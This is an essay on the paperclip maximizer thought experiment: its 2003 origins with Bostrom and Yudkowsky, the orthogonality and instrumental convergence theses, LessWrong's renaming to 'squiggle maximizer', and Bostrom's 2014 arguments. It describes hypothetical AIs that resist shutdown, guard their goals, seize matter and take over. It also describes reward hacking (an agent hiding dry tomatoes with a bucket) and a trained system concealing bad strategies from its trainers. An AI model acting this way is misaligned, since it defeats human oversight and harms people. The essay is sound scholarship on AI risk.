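# The paperclip maximizer as a popular emblem of AI risk

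## What the paperclip scenario says

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Its only final goal, meaning the only thing it wants for its own sake, is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It bears humanity no ill will but destroys it because people could interfere with paperclip production and their bodies contain usable matter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in 2003 and used it again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has since appeared in journalism, jokes, a hit browser game and satire about companies, and in September 2026 news outlets were still using it to explain why some people fear advanced AI.

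In the literature on AI risk, the example illustrates two claims that a storyteller can easily leave out. The first is that high intelligence can serve any goal, however silly. The second is that very different goals call for the same dangerous means.

### The scenario, step by step

*Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, by Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, tells the story in its usual form. It is a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and "squiggle maximizer" is a later name for the same machine. The machine starts with general intelligence and a single goal, more paperclips. Human life, learning and joy are not part of that goal, so the machine gives them no weight in its decisions. The story assumes the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together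 with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence need not bring decent goals with it.

The machine then improves its own intelligence, which it values only because a smarter machine finds better ways to make paperclips. It uses part of each gain to make further improvements, until its intelligence is far above human level. Multicore and colleagues regard this growth as the most important part of the story, but they also allow for a version without it, in which an early system takes over a heavily automated society by some narrower means.

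The machine prevents people from switching it off, because it would make no paperclips while off. It also prevents them from giving it a better goal, because it judges every change by its current goal, and a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Because it needs material, it converts the Earth, including human bodies, and then growing portions of space into paperclips and paperclip factories.

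Self-improvement, resistance to shutdown, protection of the goal and the seizure of matter are all instrumental goals, which an agent wants only because they help it reach a final goal. The claim that the machine would pursue them rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. Neither thesis implies that the machine would succeed, and the storyteller assumes that it has the power to do so.

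Multicore and colleagues explain that paperclips suited the scenario because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war, stir no feelings.

### Intelligence and goals

Both theses have their standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which appeared between Bostrom's first use of the example and his book. He asks the reader to picture intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. The argument depends heavily on that narrow definition, because a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the plan is for. Besides the paperclip machine, he imagines one that only counts the grains of sand on the Philippine island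 of Boracay and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. He thinks such machines would be easier to build than one with anything like human values.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early writer on AI risk, imagines an alien credibly offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. The thinking needed to fill the universe with paperclips is therefore ordinary, and a machine could do it without being paid.

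Bostrom qualifies his claim in several ways. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The claim also covers only intelligence, not rationality in any richer sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational and still be a superb planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues, there could be moral truths that move anyone who fully grasps them, and a machine could still be a formidable planner while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

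The most important caveat to the paperclip story, given in a footnote, is that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how likely a real laboratory is to end up with a paperclip maximizer. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that Armstrong, another writer on the subject, blurs this distinction when he sets out to defend the possibility of clever agents with strange goals but uses wording that suggests any goal is about as likely as any other. The paperclip example encourages this mistake because readers can easily take a vivid possibility for a forecast.

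Some critics reject the thesis outright. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence always comes with values built in because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This argument is about how minds have actually arisen, so it bears more on how likely a paperclip maximizer is than on whether one could exist.

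### Different goals, similar means

The second thesis has a forerunner in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to improve itself, protect its goals from alteration, protect itself from harm and acquire resources, unless its builders took care to counteract these tendencies. He used the example of a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, and predicted that a powerful enough one would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources in order to play more chess. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the reasoning about the off switch and explain it to friends, while very clever adults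 still disputed it.

Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but drops the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want, not because they have an urge to file. Bostrom's thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

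All five have exceptions. An agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice has less need to be intelligent itself. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a rock, then attaches itself and digests part of its own brain.

Even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. In another footnote Bostrom considers a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it puts its chance of success at 99.9 per cent and another inspection would raise that to 99.99. If using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for them, even this tiny gain is reason enough to keep building inspection equipment. (His 2014 book develops the point with a million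 paperclips.) The argument depends on those two conditions. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk, so this machine has a reason to leave the world alone.

### What else the story assumes

The orthogonality thesis alone implies only that a very intelligent machine could have a pointless goal. Instrumental convergence is no more alarming by itself, because a machine devoted to human welfare would also have reason to survive and gather resources, and might spend them on people. Together, the two theses imply that a machine with an alien goal would have a reason to take what humans need, though whether it acts on that reason depends on its circumstances.

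Bostrom himself says a machine has the strongest reason to expand when its goal has no upper limit and it is the first superintelligence, facing no serious rival or opposition. Expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that can't easily turn raw matter into something useful, or for one among competitors of similar strength. A machine that calculates pi might even cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits than destroying them would. The paperclip story starts with a machine that has great power, an unbounded goal and no effective check.

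Philosophers have since questioned whether an agent with a reason to seek power would act on it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that a wide range of artificial agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them. The paperclip maximizer avoids this objection only because its inventor gave it nothing else to care about. Thorstad's challenge is therefore to the scenario's starting assumption that someone would build and deploy such a single-minded agent.

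Formal work supports part of the thesis. Gallow models a superintelligence with randomly drawn desires and asks which choices it is more likely than chance to make. He finds a bias towards keeping its present desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that leave less to luck or keep more options open later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, supports the thesis more strongly. He proves that, on several definitions of power, a randomly chosen agent will tend to prefer the more powerful position, although many positions cannot be clearly ranked by power.

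Which of two positions gives an agent more power can depend on its goal, as one of Tarsney's constructions shows. There are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome is certain to avoid it in A but has a 5/6 chance in B, so it picks A. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome has a 1/3 chance in A and a 1/2 chance in B, so it picks B. An observer who does not know the goal therefore cannot predict the choice.

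The difficulty shrinks as an agent gets close to absolute power, because being able to bring about any outcome helps with nearly every goal. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about machines with a good chance of gaining such power, and perhaps rather little about machines in a crowded world where even the strongest cannot hope for it. The paperclip story assumes the first setting, so a reader who expects the second can accept both theses and still doubt the story's ending.

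### Where the wrong goal comes from

The story doesn't specify how the machine came to have the goal of making paperclips. Writers on AI safety distinguish two kinds of failure. In outer misalignment, people give an AI the wrong goal, for example by telling it to make paperclips without limit. In inner misalignment, people aim for one goal but the AI ends up with another.

Small experiments have produced both kinds of failure, and Thorstad describes an example of each under different names. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of dry tomatoes it could *see* low. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This satisfied the reward, but the reward was wrong, so the failure was outer. In another, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored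 the chests. The researchers had not asked for this second goal, so the failure was inner.

Thorstad doubts that such failures would become catastrophic, because many of the examples come from very simple systems and modern language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The reply is good evidence that the model understands what people value, but weaker evidence of how it would act, since the orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that knows exactly what people value and pursues something else.

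The paperclip story fits both readings. Multicore and colleagues report that many people take it as a story about a bad instruction, while Yudkowsky has since said that the original lesson concerned a goal nobody gave. Better instructions would help against the first kind of failure, an outer one, but would do little against the second, an inner one.

### Four questions for any retelling

A retelling can keep the paperclips and the dead humans and lose the argument. Four questions help to locate the loss.

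The paperclip scenario points towards outer misalignment if the machine got its goal from a factory owner's careless order, and towards inner misalignment if the goal came from a training process that went wrong. If the author doesn't say where the goal came from, readers will probably imagine the owner.

The paperclip scenario assumes that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. To readers who don't know this, the machine seems contradictory, because it is clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to see that paperclips are not worth it.

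In Bostrom's scenario, the machine kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could be made into paperclips. If a retelling omits these reasons, the machine seems to kill out of malice or because it has broken down, which are different fears from the one Bostrom described.

The paperclips in the scenario stand for almost any goal. Readers who miss this can reasonably conclude that avoiding the danger only requires not putting a superintelligence in charge of making paperclips.

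## The first paperclips, in 2003, and the dispute over what they meant

Some people read the paperclip story as being about a bad instruction, others as being about a goal nobody gave, and both groups can cite something from 2003. Bostrom published the example that summer and blamed a mistake by the machine's designers. Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips on a mailing list a few months earlier. He has since said that he meant a goal no designer chose, and that the popular version is wrong.

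### Two sentences in a conference paper

The example takes up two sentences of Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a conference paper of about six pages. He warns at the start that he has space for only a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas.

One of the sentences belongs to a list of ways in which superintelligence (which for Bostrom excludes corporations) would differ from earlier technologies. It might arrive suddenly, for instance, and people could copy it at almost no cost. On motives, Bostrom first observes that humans rarely make willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no desire to rebel. It could just as well have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it would then resist any attempt to change that goal. Both examples illustrate that people should not expect a machine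 to share human motives, whether resentment or good sense.

This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated more fully nine years later. Both versions concern what is possible rather than what is likely.

Two sections later, Bostrom explains this resistance by saying that a rational machine judges any change of goal by the goal it already has. His example there is friendliness, not paperclips. He concludes, optimistically, that a machine with a friendly top goal will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness, just as a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you.

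He limits the argument to machines with an explicit top goal. People have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal at all, so the argument may not apply to them. He takes this as a reason to build machines that do have one, since a friendly machine of that kind would stay friendly. But the same design would make a mistaken goal permanent. The argument also covers only changes that the machine makes on purpose, a limit that became important later. A goal could still shift by accident while engineers were training or modifying the machine.

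Bostrom mentions paperclips again in the final section, where he asks whether people should speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. Its makers might fail to give it the goal of philanthropy, he writes. They might build it to serve only a small group, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make a big mistake in designing its goal system and give it the top goal of making paperclips. The machine would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. A subtler mistake could lead to a false utopia, a world that looks desirable now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. He advises people to be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence, because they might get it.

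In Bostrom's account, the paperclip mistake is made in setting the machine's top goal, before anyone gives it an instruction. Nobody in the passage owns a factory or asks for paperclips, and the machine builds the factories itself. Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom suggests that people who worry about wording a request badly could ask the superintelligence to work out what they meant. He adds that this option does not excuse carelessness about the top goal, presumably because only a machine with a suitable goal would help.

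The paperclips first appeared in print as a warning about design, in a paper where Bostrom favours building superintelligence. He thinks the overall risk is probably lowest if people build it "with great care, as soon as possible". He expects someone to build it sooner or later in any case, and it could protect humanity from other dangers, such as weapons based on advanced nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive its risks and then face those of superintelligence as well.

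### Who wrote "paperclips" first

Yudkowsky sent the message on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits such as ageing. He expected the hostile AIs that worried him to have none of the qualities under discussion except "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this seems extremely stupid to people only because they judge it with their full moral equipment. In the same thread he gave AIXI-tl, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general problem-solver, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective, unalterably hostile and not sentient.

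The remark about stupidity makes much the same point as Bostrom's sentence about motives. The lines about paperclips don't mention a factory or molecules, and they don't explain how the machine got its goal.

The detailed chronology of Bostrom's paper comes from research by Claude, an AI model, reproduced in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. According to the comment, Bostrom wrote the paper for InterSymp 2003, a conference on systems research and cybernetics held in Baden-Baden, Germany, from 28 July to 2 August. The paper is missing from an archived copy of his homepage from 29 July but appears in one from 5 August. By these dates, Yudkowsky's message came nearly five months earlier. But conferences ask for papers well in advance, so Bostrom probably wrote his in the first half of 2003 or even in late 2002, and he may have had the example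 before Yudkowsky posted.

Other evidence supports parts of this chronology. Forum members had separately found the March message and quoted the same words under the same date. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an older encyclopedia entry on the idea, cites Bostrom's paper as part of a 2003 volume on decision making in humans and machines. In the paper, Bostrom cites a web publication by Yudkowsky and dates it to 2003, which suggests that he finished the paper that year.

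The AI model's report is the only source for the homepage dates and for the results of its search of old mailing lists. The search found no mention of paperclips before March 2003 on Extropians or on SL4, a 21,302-message list that Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The earliest discussion it found on SL4 dates from June 2004, when members already treated the idea as familiar. The lack of earlier results is weak evidence, because the AI model may have missed something and couldn't search private conversations.

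Bostrom knew Yudkowsky's work. He cites Yudkowsky for an experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out, and for the idea that a machine's top goal should be friendliness. He cites nobody for the paperclips. Since he credited the other two ideas, he would probably have credited this one if he had knowingly taken it from something Yudkowsky wrote. This slightly favours independent invention, although the example could also have come up in a conversation that nobody recorded.

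Yudkowsky claims the idea tentatively. In 2018 Sam Harris, an American writer and podcast host, asked him whether it had started with Bostrom. "As far as I know, it's me," he answered, then added that it could still be Bostrom. He explained that someone had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began, and that if it did begin there, he was the first to say "paperclips". The transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation Yudkowsky co-founded.

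In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message. He remembered it describing people losing control of an AI's goal, which the AI then fulfils most efficiently by making tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. No one appears to have found it.

Yudkowsky therefore made the earliest known public mention of the paperclips, and Bostrom gave the earliest known account of what the machine would do with the Earth. The missing message matters mainly because it could show that Yudkowsky's later explanation of the example was also his original one.

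### A goal that nobody chose

Yudkowsky told Harris that the example began as a reply to someone who had argued that people had no business constraining minds smarter than their own, because whatever such minds created would be worthwhile. He sympathised with the sentiment but thought it rested on a factual mistake about what happens when an AI becomes much more powerful. In MIRI's transcript he describes his fear as a "randomly rolled utility function", meaning a rule for scoring outcomes that is in effect chosen at random. The highest-scoring outcome might happen to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip.

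On this account, paperclips stand for something worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view. A person might accept that future minds will value things no human can understand, and that some of those things would seem precious if humans did understand them, but no amount of understanding would make paperclips seem precious.

In a December 2018 tweet, Yudkowsky described the paperclip shape as the one with the "maximum utility per gram", which explains why the paperclips are so small. Suppose the machine earns one point for each object of a certain kind, whatever its size. Its matter is limited, so it scores most by making the smallest objects that still count. A gram of matter makes roughly one ordinary paperclip or an astronomical number of molecular ones. Many scoring rules would reward small objects in this way.

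Yudkowsky does not think the argument depends on size. In a later forum exchange he wrote that giant mechanical clocks would illustrate it equally well, as long as they were just as worthless. Another participant asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never considered the question before and guessed about one in four. He added that he might be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude, which could put the chance as low as 1 in 40 or even 1 in 400.

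He has also described how such a goal might arise. A company tries to teach a research AI to obey orders safely, and seems to be succeeding. Nobody can read the system's preferences, because they are spread across neural networks that depend on other neural networks. The staff correct the bad behaviour they notice, so only the strategies they cannot see survive. Eventually the system understands people well enough to predict what its trainers will reward and what they do not want to hear. When someone proposes slowing down, someone else replies that rival countries have stolen a copy of the code. The system goes on modifying itself, and its final goal grows out of something like a counter of reward signals on a computer chip. The arrangement of matter that best satisfies this goal may happen to resemble a paperclip.

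Nobody in this story asks for paperclips or wants them. On the podcast Yudkowsky complained that retellings had turned the example into a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He expects the first general AI to come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. He said the people at such laboratories are not foolish enough to tell a powerful AI to make paperclips, make money or end all war, and that scriptwriters invent such orders because their plots need somebody to be stupid. He worries instead about the technical difficulty of giving a machine a particular goal and getting it to keep that goal and act on it. In October 2022 he wrote on Twitter that the lesson people draw from the popular version is "false and not valuable".

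He is confident that nobody would give a foolish order, but he offers little evidence for this prediction. A goal can also be wrong without looking foolish. The false utopia in Bostrom's paper could come from a goal that seems admirable to everyone who approves it.

### From paperclips to squiggles

Before the renaming, LessWrong's reference entry, which members can edit, described the paperclip maximizer as showing how an AI "designed competently and without malice" could destroy humanity, and credited the example to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom's example only partly matches that description, since his programmers had no malice but did make a big mistake.

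LessWrong's entry by Multicore and colleagues was still titled *Paperclip Maximizer* in September 2020, when one surviving copy was last edited. By April 2023 its title was "Squiggle Maximizer", with the old name in brackets. Its edit history shows that Raymond Arnold, one of the editors, rewrote it in two rounds, changing both the credit for the idea and the account of its intended lesson.

| Stage | Credit for the idea | Intended lesson |
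|---|---|---|
| Before the renaming | Bostrom (2003) | Even a competently designed AI could destroy humanity |
| Arnold's first rewriting | Conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003 | Inner misalignment, as a plain fact |
| Arnold's second rewriting | Yudkowsky, on the Extropians list | Inner misalignment, as something Yudkowsky "has since stated" |

The second rewriting made the historical note more accurate, because the note now reports what Yudkowsky says about the past instead of asserting it as fact. The credit line became less accurate in one respect. It now says that Yudkowsky first mentioned a machine that collects molecular squiggles in a mailing list post, but in his March 2003 message he wrote about manufacturing paperclips.

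Ryan Greenblatt, another contributor, later softened the entry's conclusions. It had stated that any future general AI must have human values to avoid destroying humanity. It now limits this claim to an AI with full power over everything it could ever reach, and requires only something "sufficiently close" to human values. Greenblatt also weakened the claim that human values do not emerge spontaneously in a machine, writing instead that they seem unlikely to. In a footnote, he allowed that moral truths might guide a machine.

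The editors did not change the name throughout the entry. The opening of the version by Multicore and colleagues now refers to paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles, but the machine described further down still improves its intelligence to get more paperclips. The editors did drop a sentence saying that a machine of roughly human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them. The part about buying would not apply to molecular squiggles, which nobody sells.

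### Whether the popular version is a misreading

The surviving texts from 2003 support the complaint about the factory. Neither Yudkowsky's message nor Bostrom's paper describes a paperclip company or a machine that takes orders from one, so later storytellers must have added these details.

Readers who concluded that the danger lay in giving a superintelligence the wrong goal understood Bostrom reasonably well. He explicitly blames the programmers and soon afterwards warns about careless wishes. Wikipedia traces the thought experiment to Bostrom's paper, not to the mailing list, so readers who look up the source will find a design mistake there. The popular version seems to elaborate on Bostrom's sentence more than it distorts Yudkowsky's message.

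Readers could also have learned the same lesson from LessWrong itself. The old entry set the paperclip machine beside several others with badly chosen goals, which are still in the entry today. One eliminates cancer by vaporising everybody. Another turns all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. A third, from a 2008 work by Yudkowsky, aims to increase the number of smiles and covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. LessWrong concluded that people would have to program a safe AI with human values, or with the ability and the goal of working them out. This suggests that the task is to choose the right goal, which is the lesson that the historical note now treats as a misunderstanding.

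Yudkowsky is the best witness to what he meant in 2003, but he gave his fullest explanations about fifteen years later, and the March message fits either reading. Bostrom may have heard a longer version in conversation and simplified it, though nobody has produced a record of one. The claim that the example was originally about inner misalignment currently rests on Yudkowsky's memory.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky may also have been closer in 2003 than the later argument suggests. The terms "inner misalignment" and "outer misalignment" did not yet exist. Bostrom calls the paperclip goal "completely arbitrary", which would be an odd way to describe something the programmers wanted. His "mistake in designing its goal system" could mean that they wrote down the wrong goal or that they designed a system that failed to hold the right one. His preference for machines with an explicit top goal makes the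 first reading more likely, because someone has to write an explicit goal down. Even so, the engineers in Yudkowsky's long scenario, like Bostrom's programmers, mean well and design something that turns out differently from what they intended.

### One example or two

Several LessWrong members objected to the new name. They argued that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas, even if they share a history, and that a phrase's origin does not determine its current meaning. A machine that makes literal paperclips because someone told it to is not a squiggle maximizer, so the new title does not describe it. One member accused the editors of removing the familiar idea from the record and moving old discussions under a heading that did not fit them. The list of posts that Multicore and colleagues attach to the entry partly supports this, since it includes a link to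 an article about paperclip maximizers in *The Economist* and a post about a Halloween costume called "Paperclipperer", both from before the renaming.

The objection was stronger when the squiggle entry was the only one. LessWrong now has a separate entry under the old name, *paperclip maximizer*, last updated in October 2025, which refers readers to the squiggle entry. Its text matches Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an article written mainly by Yudkowsky on a website of technical explanations. It defines the maximizer as a machine that estimates, for each action it considers, how many paperclips will exist and how many seconds each will last, then picks the action with the highest expected total. Ten paperclips that last 100 seconds each count as much as one that lasts 1,000 seconds. The definition doesn't specify where the goal came from, so it covers both a machine that followed a foolish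 order and one whose training went wrong.

According to a note below Arbital's article, specialists also use the term more loosely. When they predict that an AI will become a paperclip maximizer, they may mean only that its goal will not match human preferences, and that a world arranged to suit it would be as worthless to people as a world of paperclips. The goal need not be as simple or as easy to understand as making paperclips. This broader use explains some of the confusion, since newcomers naturally take the paperclips literally.

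Some members defended the popular version as a teaching device. One thought it was a good story for beginners even though nobody expects it to happen as told, and asked why anyone should think molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips. The squiggle version needs more defending than the story of a machine that takes an order too literally, because the listener has to believe that training could leave a powerful machine with a goal unrelated to what its trainers wanted.

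In January 2023 a member asked on the forum what was wrong with the paperclip scenario, since nearly every introduction to AI risk they had seen used the popular version. One participant replied that people could draw two lessons from the story of the order. The less useful one is that people should not give an AI a silly goal. The better one is that any imprecisely stated goal becomes dangerous when a powerful machine pursues it literally, because the machine will satisfy the wording and miss the purpose. Another participant worried that people would correctly decide that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximizer, and then wrongly dismiss the whole risk. A third asked why Yudkowsky had waited so long to correct such a widespread mistake, though he had complained about the factory version to Harris almost five years earlier.

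Another forum writer illustrated the difference with a man called John and his superintelligent AI, Mary. In the usual story, John asks for as many paperclips as Mary can get. She empties his bank account, opens factories and kills everyone who might switch her off. Like a genie, she twists his wish, and the listener supposes that John should have worded it better. In the writer's alternative, John asks for ten paperclips and Mary makes mountains of them. He asks for a million dollars and a holiday in Bali, and she makes more paperclips. She wants paperclips because of some quirk in her design or training, so John could not have prevented this by wording his requests differently.

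Modern language models have made the choice between versions of the story more important. One forum writer recalled that around 2015 many people on LessWrong pictured an AI that would follow a flawed instruction literally, with destructive results. He pointed out that current models usually do what their users mean. This is a fair criticism of the version in which Mary takes John's request too literally, but a weaker one of the version in which she understands him and ignores him.

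Yudkowsky told Harris that people tend to have trouble with different parts of the scenario. In MIRI's transcript, he says some respect intelligence so much that they cannot see why a brilliant machine would bother with paperclips. Others think of AI as a lifeless tool that does what it is told, so they find endless paperclips natural but doubt that such a thing could become powerful. The factory version suits the second group and probably strengthens their belief that an AI only ever follows instructions. One LessWrong member blamed the misunderstanding partly on repetition of the same example. He thought that if writers had used many different objects, listeners could have compared the stories and worked out what they had in common.

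## The paperclip passages in Bostrom's 2014 book

Paperclips take up very little of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). The index lists twelve pages under "paperclip AI", out of 260 pages of main text, and several of those pages mention paperclips only in a phrase. Bostrom gives most of the book to how people might build a superintelligence, how quickly it could gain power and how they might control it. He also chose a different emblem for the book, which opens with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg, hoping that a tame owl will help them build their nests, and who put off the question of how to tame one.

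### An easy goal to program

Bostrom first mentions the paperclip maximizer on page 107, in the chapter on intelligence and goals. He lists it beside the sand-counting and pi-calculating machines from his 2012 paper. Its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its "future light cone", the region of space and time that its actions could ever affect.

Bostrom also explains why somebody might build a machine with a pointless goal. It is easy to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored, but very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing or global justice. A pointless goal is also easier for a machine to learn. A programmer who wants to get a self-improving AI working as quickly as possible, and mainly cares that it behaves impressively, would therefore tend to choose one.

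In Bostrom's account, the programmer picks a worthless goal because it is convenient. The goal does not come from a careless order or a training process that goes wrong. This assumes that programmers write a machine's goal in code, which is not how companies produce today's language models. But developers who train their systems still have a reason to reward whatever is easy to measure, as researchers did with an agent that put a bucket over its head to avoid seeing dry tomatoes.

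Chapter 8 opens with the argument that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of building a superintelligence. The main example there is a machine that calculates pi. The paperclips appear in brackets, on a page that the index does not list.

Paperclips come up briefly in Chapter 9, on ways of controlling a superintelligence, where Bostrom imagines several AIs of similar strength keeping one another in check. One of them might still spend its share of power on an arbitrary goal such as paperclips, but it would destroy nobody. He compares this to a billionaire who endows a foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission, which would waste an opportunity without threatening humanity.

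### Infrastructure profusion

The longest paperclip passage, on pages 123 to 125, is part of a discussion of "malignant" failures, which would end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A project cannot learn from such a failure and try again. It must also succeed at a great deal before it can fail this way, because only a very capable machine could do so much damage.

In one kind of malignant failure, which Bostrom calls "perverse instantiation", a machine satisfies its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. If the goal is to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. In another kind, "infrastructure profusion", the machine turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal, which prevents a future that people would value.

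Bostrom introduces infrastructure profusion with a machine whose goal is to maximise a reward signal, and which has seized control of the signal and fixed it at full strength. The machine keeps acting on the outside world, though one might expect it to lose interest, like an addict with an endless supply. Holding the signal at full strength may take very little effort, and the signal is still the only thing the machine values, so it devotes everything else it has to protecting it. It can always add another backup or another layer of defence. If it runs out of ideas, it can build more computers to search for risks it has missed.

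Bostrom gives two short examples. In the "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", an AI with the goal of settling the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms in the bodies of anyone who once cared about the answer. In "Paperclip AI", an AI that manages factory production has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then increasingly large parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

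The mathematical example illustrates infrastructure profusion more clearly, because the proof itself is harmless and all the damage comes from the hardware. In the paperclip example, some of the damage comes from the factories (infrastructure profusion) and some from the excess paperclips, which Bostrom counts as perverse instantiation.

The factory matters to the dispute over what the paperclip story means. Bostrom does not specify who chose the goal, but a factory system that maximises output suggests an owner who got what he asked for. Neither text from 2003 had a factory, but Bostrom had added one by 2014, so writers who took the example from the book did not have to invent it.

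The paperclip example has remained in use more than the term "infrastructure profusion". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, last edited in January 2022, consists of a one-sentence definition and a reference to these pages of the book, and no posts are filed under it.

### Exactly one million paperclips

Bostrom spends most of the passage arguing that an order for a modest number of paperclips would be no safer than an unlimited one. A reader who knows only the popular version could blame the words "as many as possible" and conclude that the owner should ask for a fixed number.

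Suppose first that the goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After building a factory and making a million, the machine would keep going, because its senses and memory could be wrong and it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. Making more paperclips slightly reduces the chance that the true total is below a million and sacrifices nothing else it cares about.

If the goal is exactly one million paperclips, making more would miss it, so the machine stops production and starts checking whether it has met the goal. Some illustrative numbers, not taken from the book, show why it would not stop checking.

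Suppose that after one count the machine is 99.9999 per cent sure that it has succeeded. A recount would catch nine out of ten possible errors, and the machine would then correct them, so its chance of success would rise to 99.99999 per cent. If success is worth 1 to the machine and failure is worth 0, recounting raises the expected value by nine in ten million. The machine recounts even for this small gain because nothing else has any value to it.

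A second recount of the same quality would gain a tenth as much, and a third a tenth of that. The total gain could never exceed one in a million, but the machine would still prefer each recount to stopping. It could also inspect every paperclip against the specification repeatedly. It might have hallucinated the paperclips or have false memories of making them, so it could build an unlimited amount of computing hardware to look for some obscure way it had failed. Humans would see this as giving up a planet for almost nothing, but the machine places no value on the planet.

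This is a fuller version of the 32-paperclip footnote in Bostrom's 2012 paper, and it has the same weak point. The gain from each check is so small that a tiny drawback would outweigh it. If a recount in the illustration carried a one-in-a-million risk of ruining the whole batch beyond repair, the risk would slightly exceed the gain, and the machine should stop.

A check that provoked people into switching the machine off would not be worth making, for the same reason. Bostrom's example therefore depends on the machine having what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. Such a machine could ignore human resistance and would probably find ways to check the paperclips without putting them at risk. A weaker machine with the same goal might have good reason to leave the warehouse alone.

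### Remedies and their weaknesses

Few buyers care about one paperclip more or less, so Bostrom next considers a goal of between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips. Small miscounts would no longer matter, but the machine still could not rule out that it had failed, because it might be hallucinating the whole warehouse and the true number might be zero. He concludes that it would go on counting.

Another remedy changes how the machine chooses a plan, rather than changing the goal as the range does. The machine accepts the first plan that it thinks has, say, a 95 per cent chance of producing a million paperclips, instead of searching for the best one. This removes the pressure to keep improving on a 99.9999 per cent chance, and it looks like the way a sensible person works.

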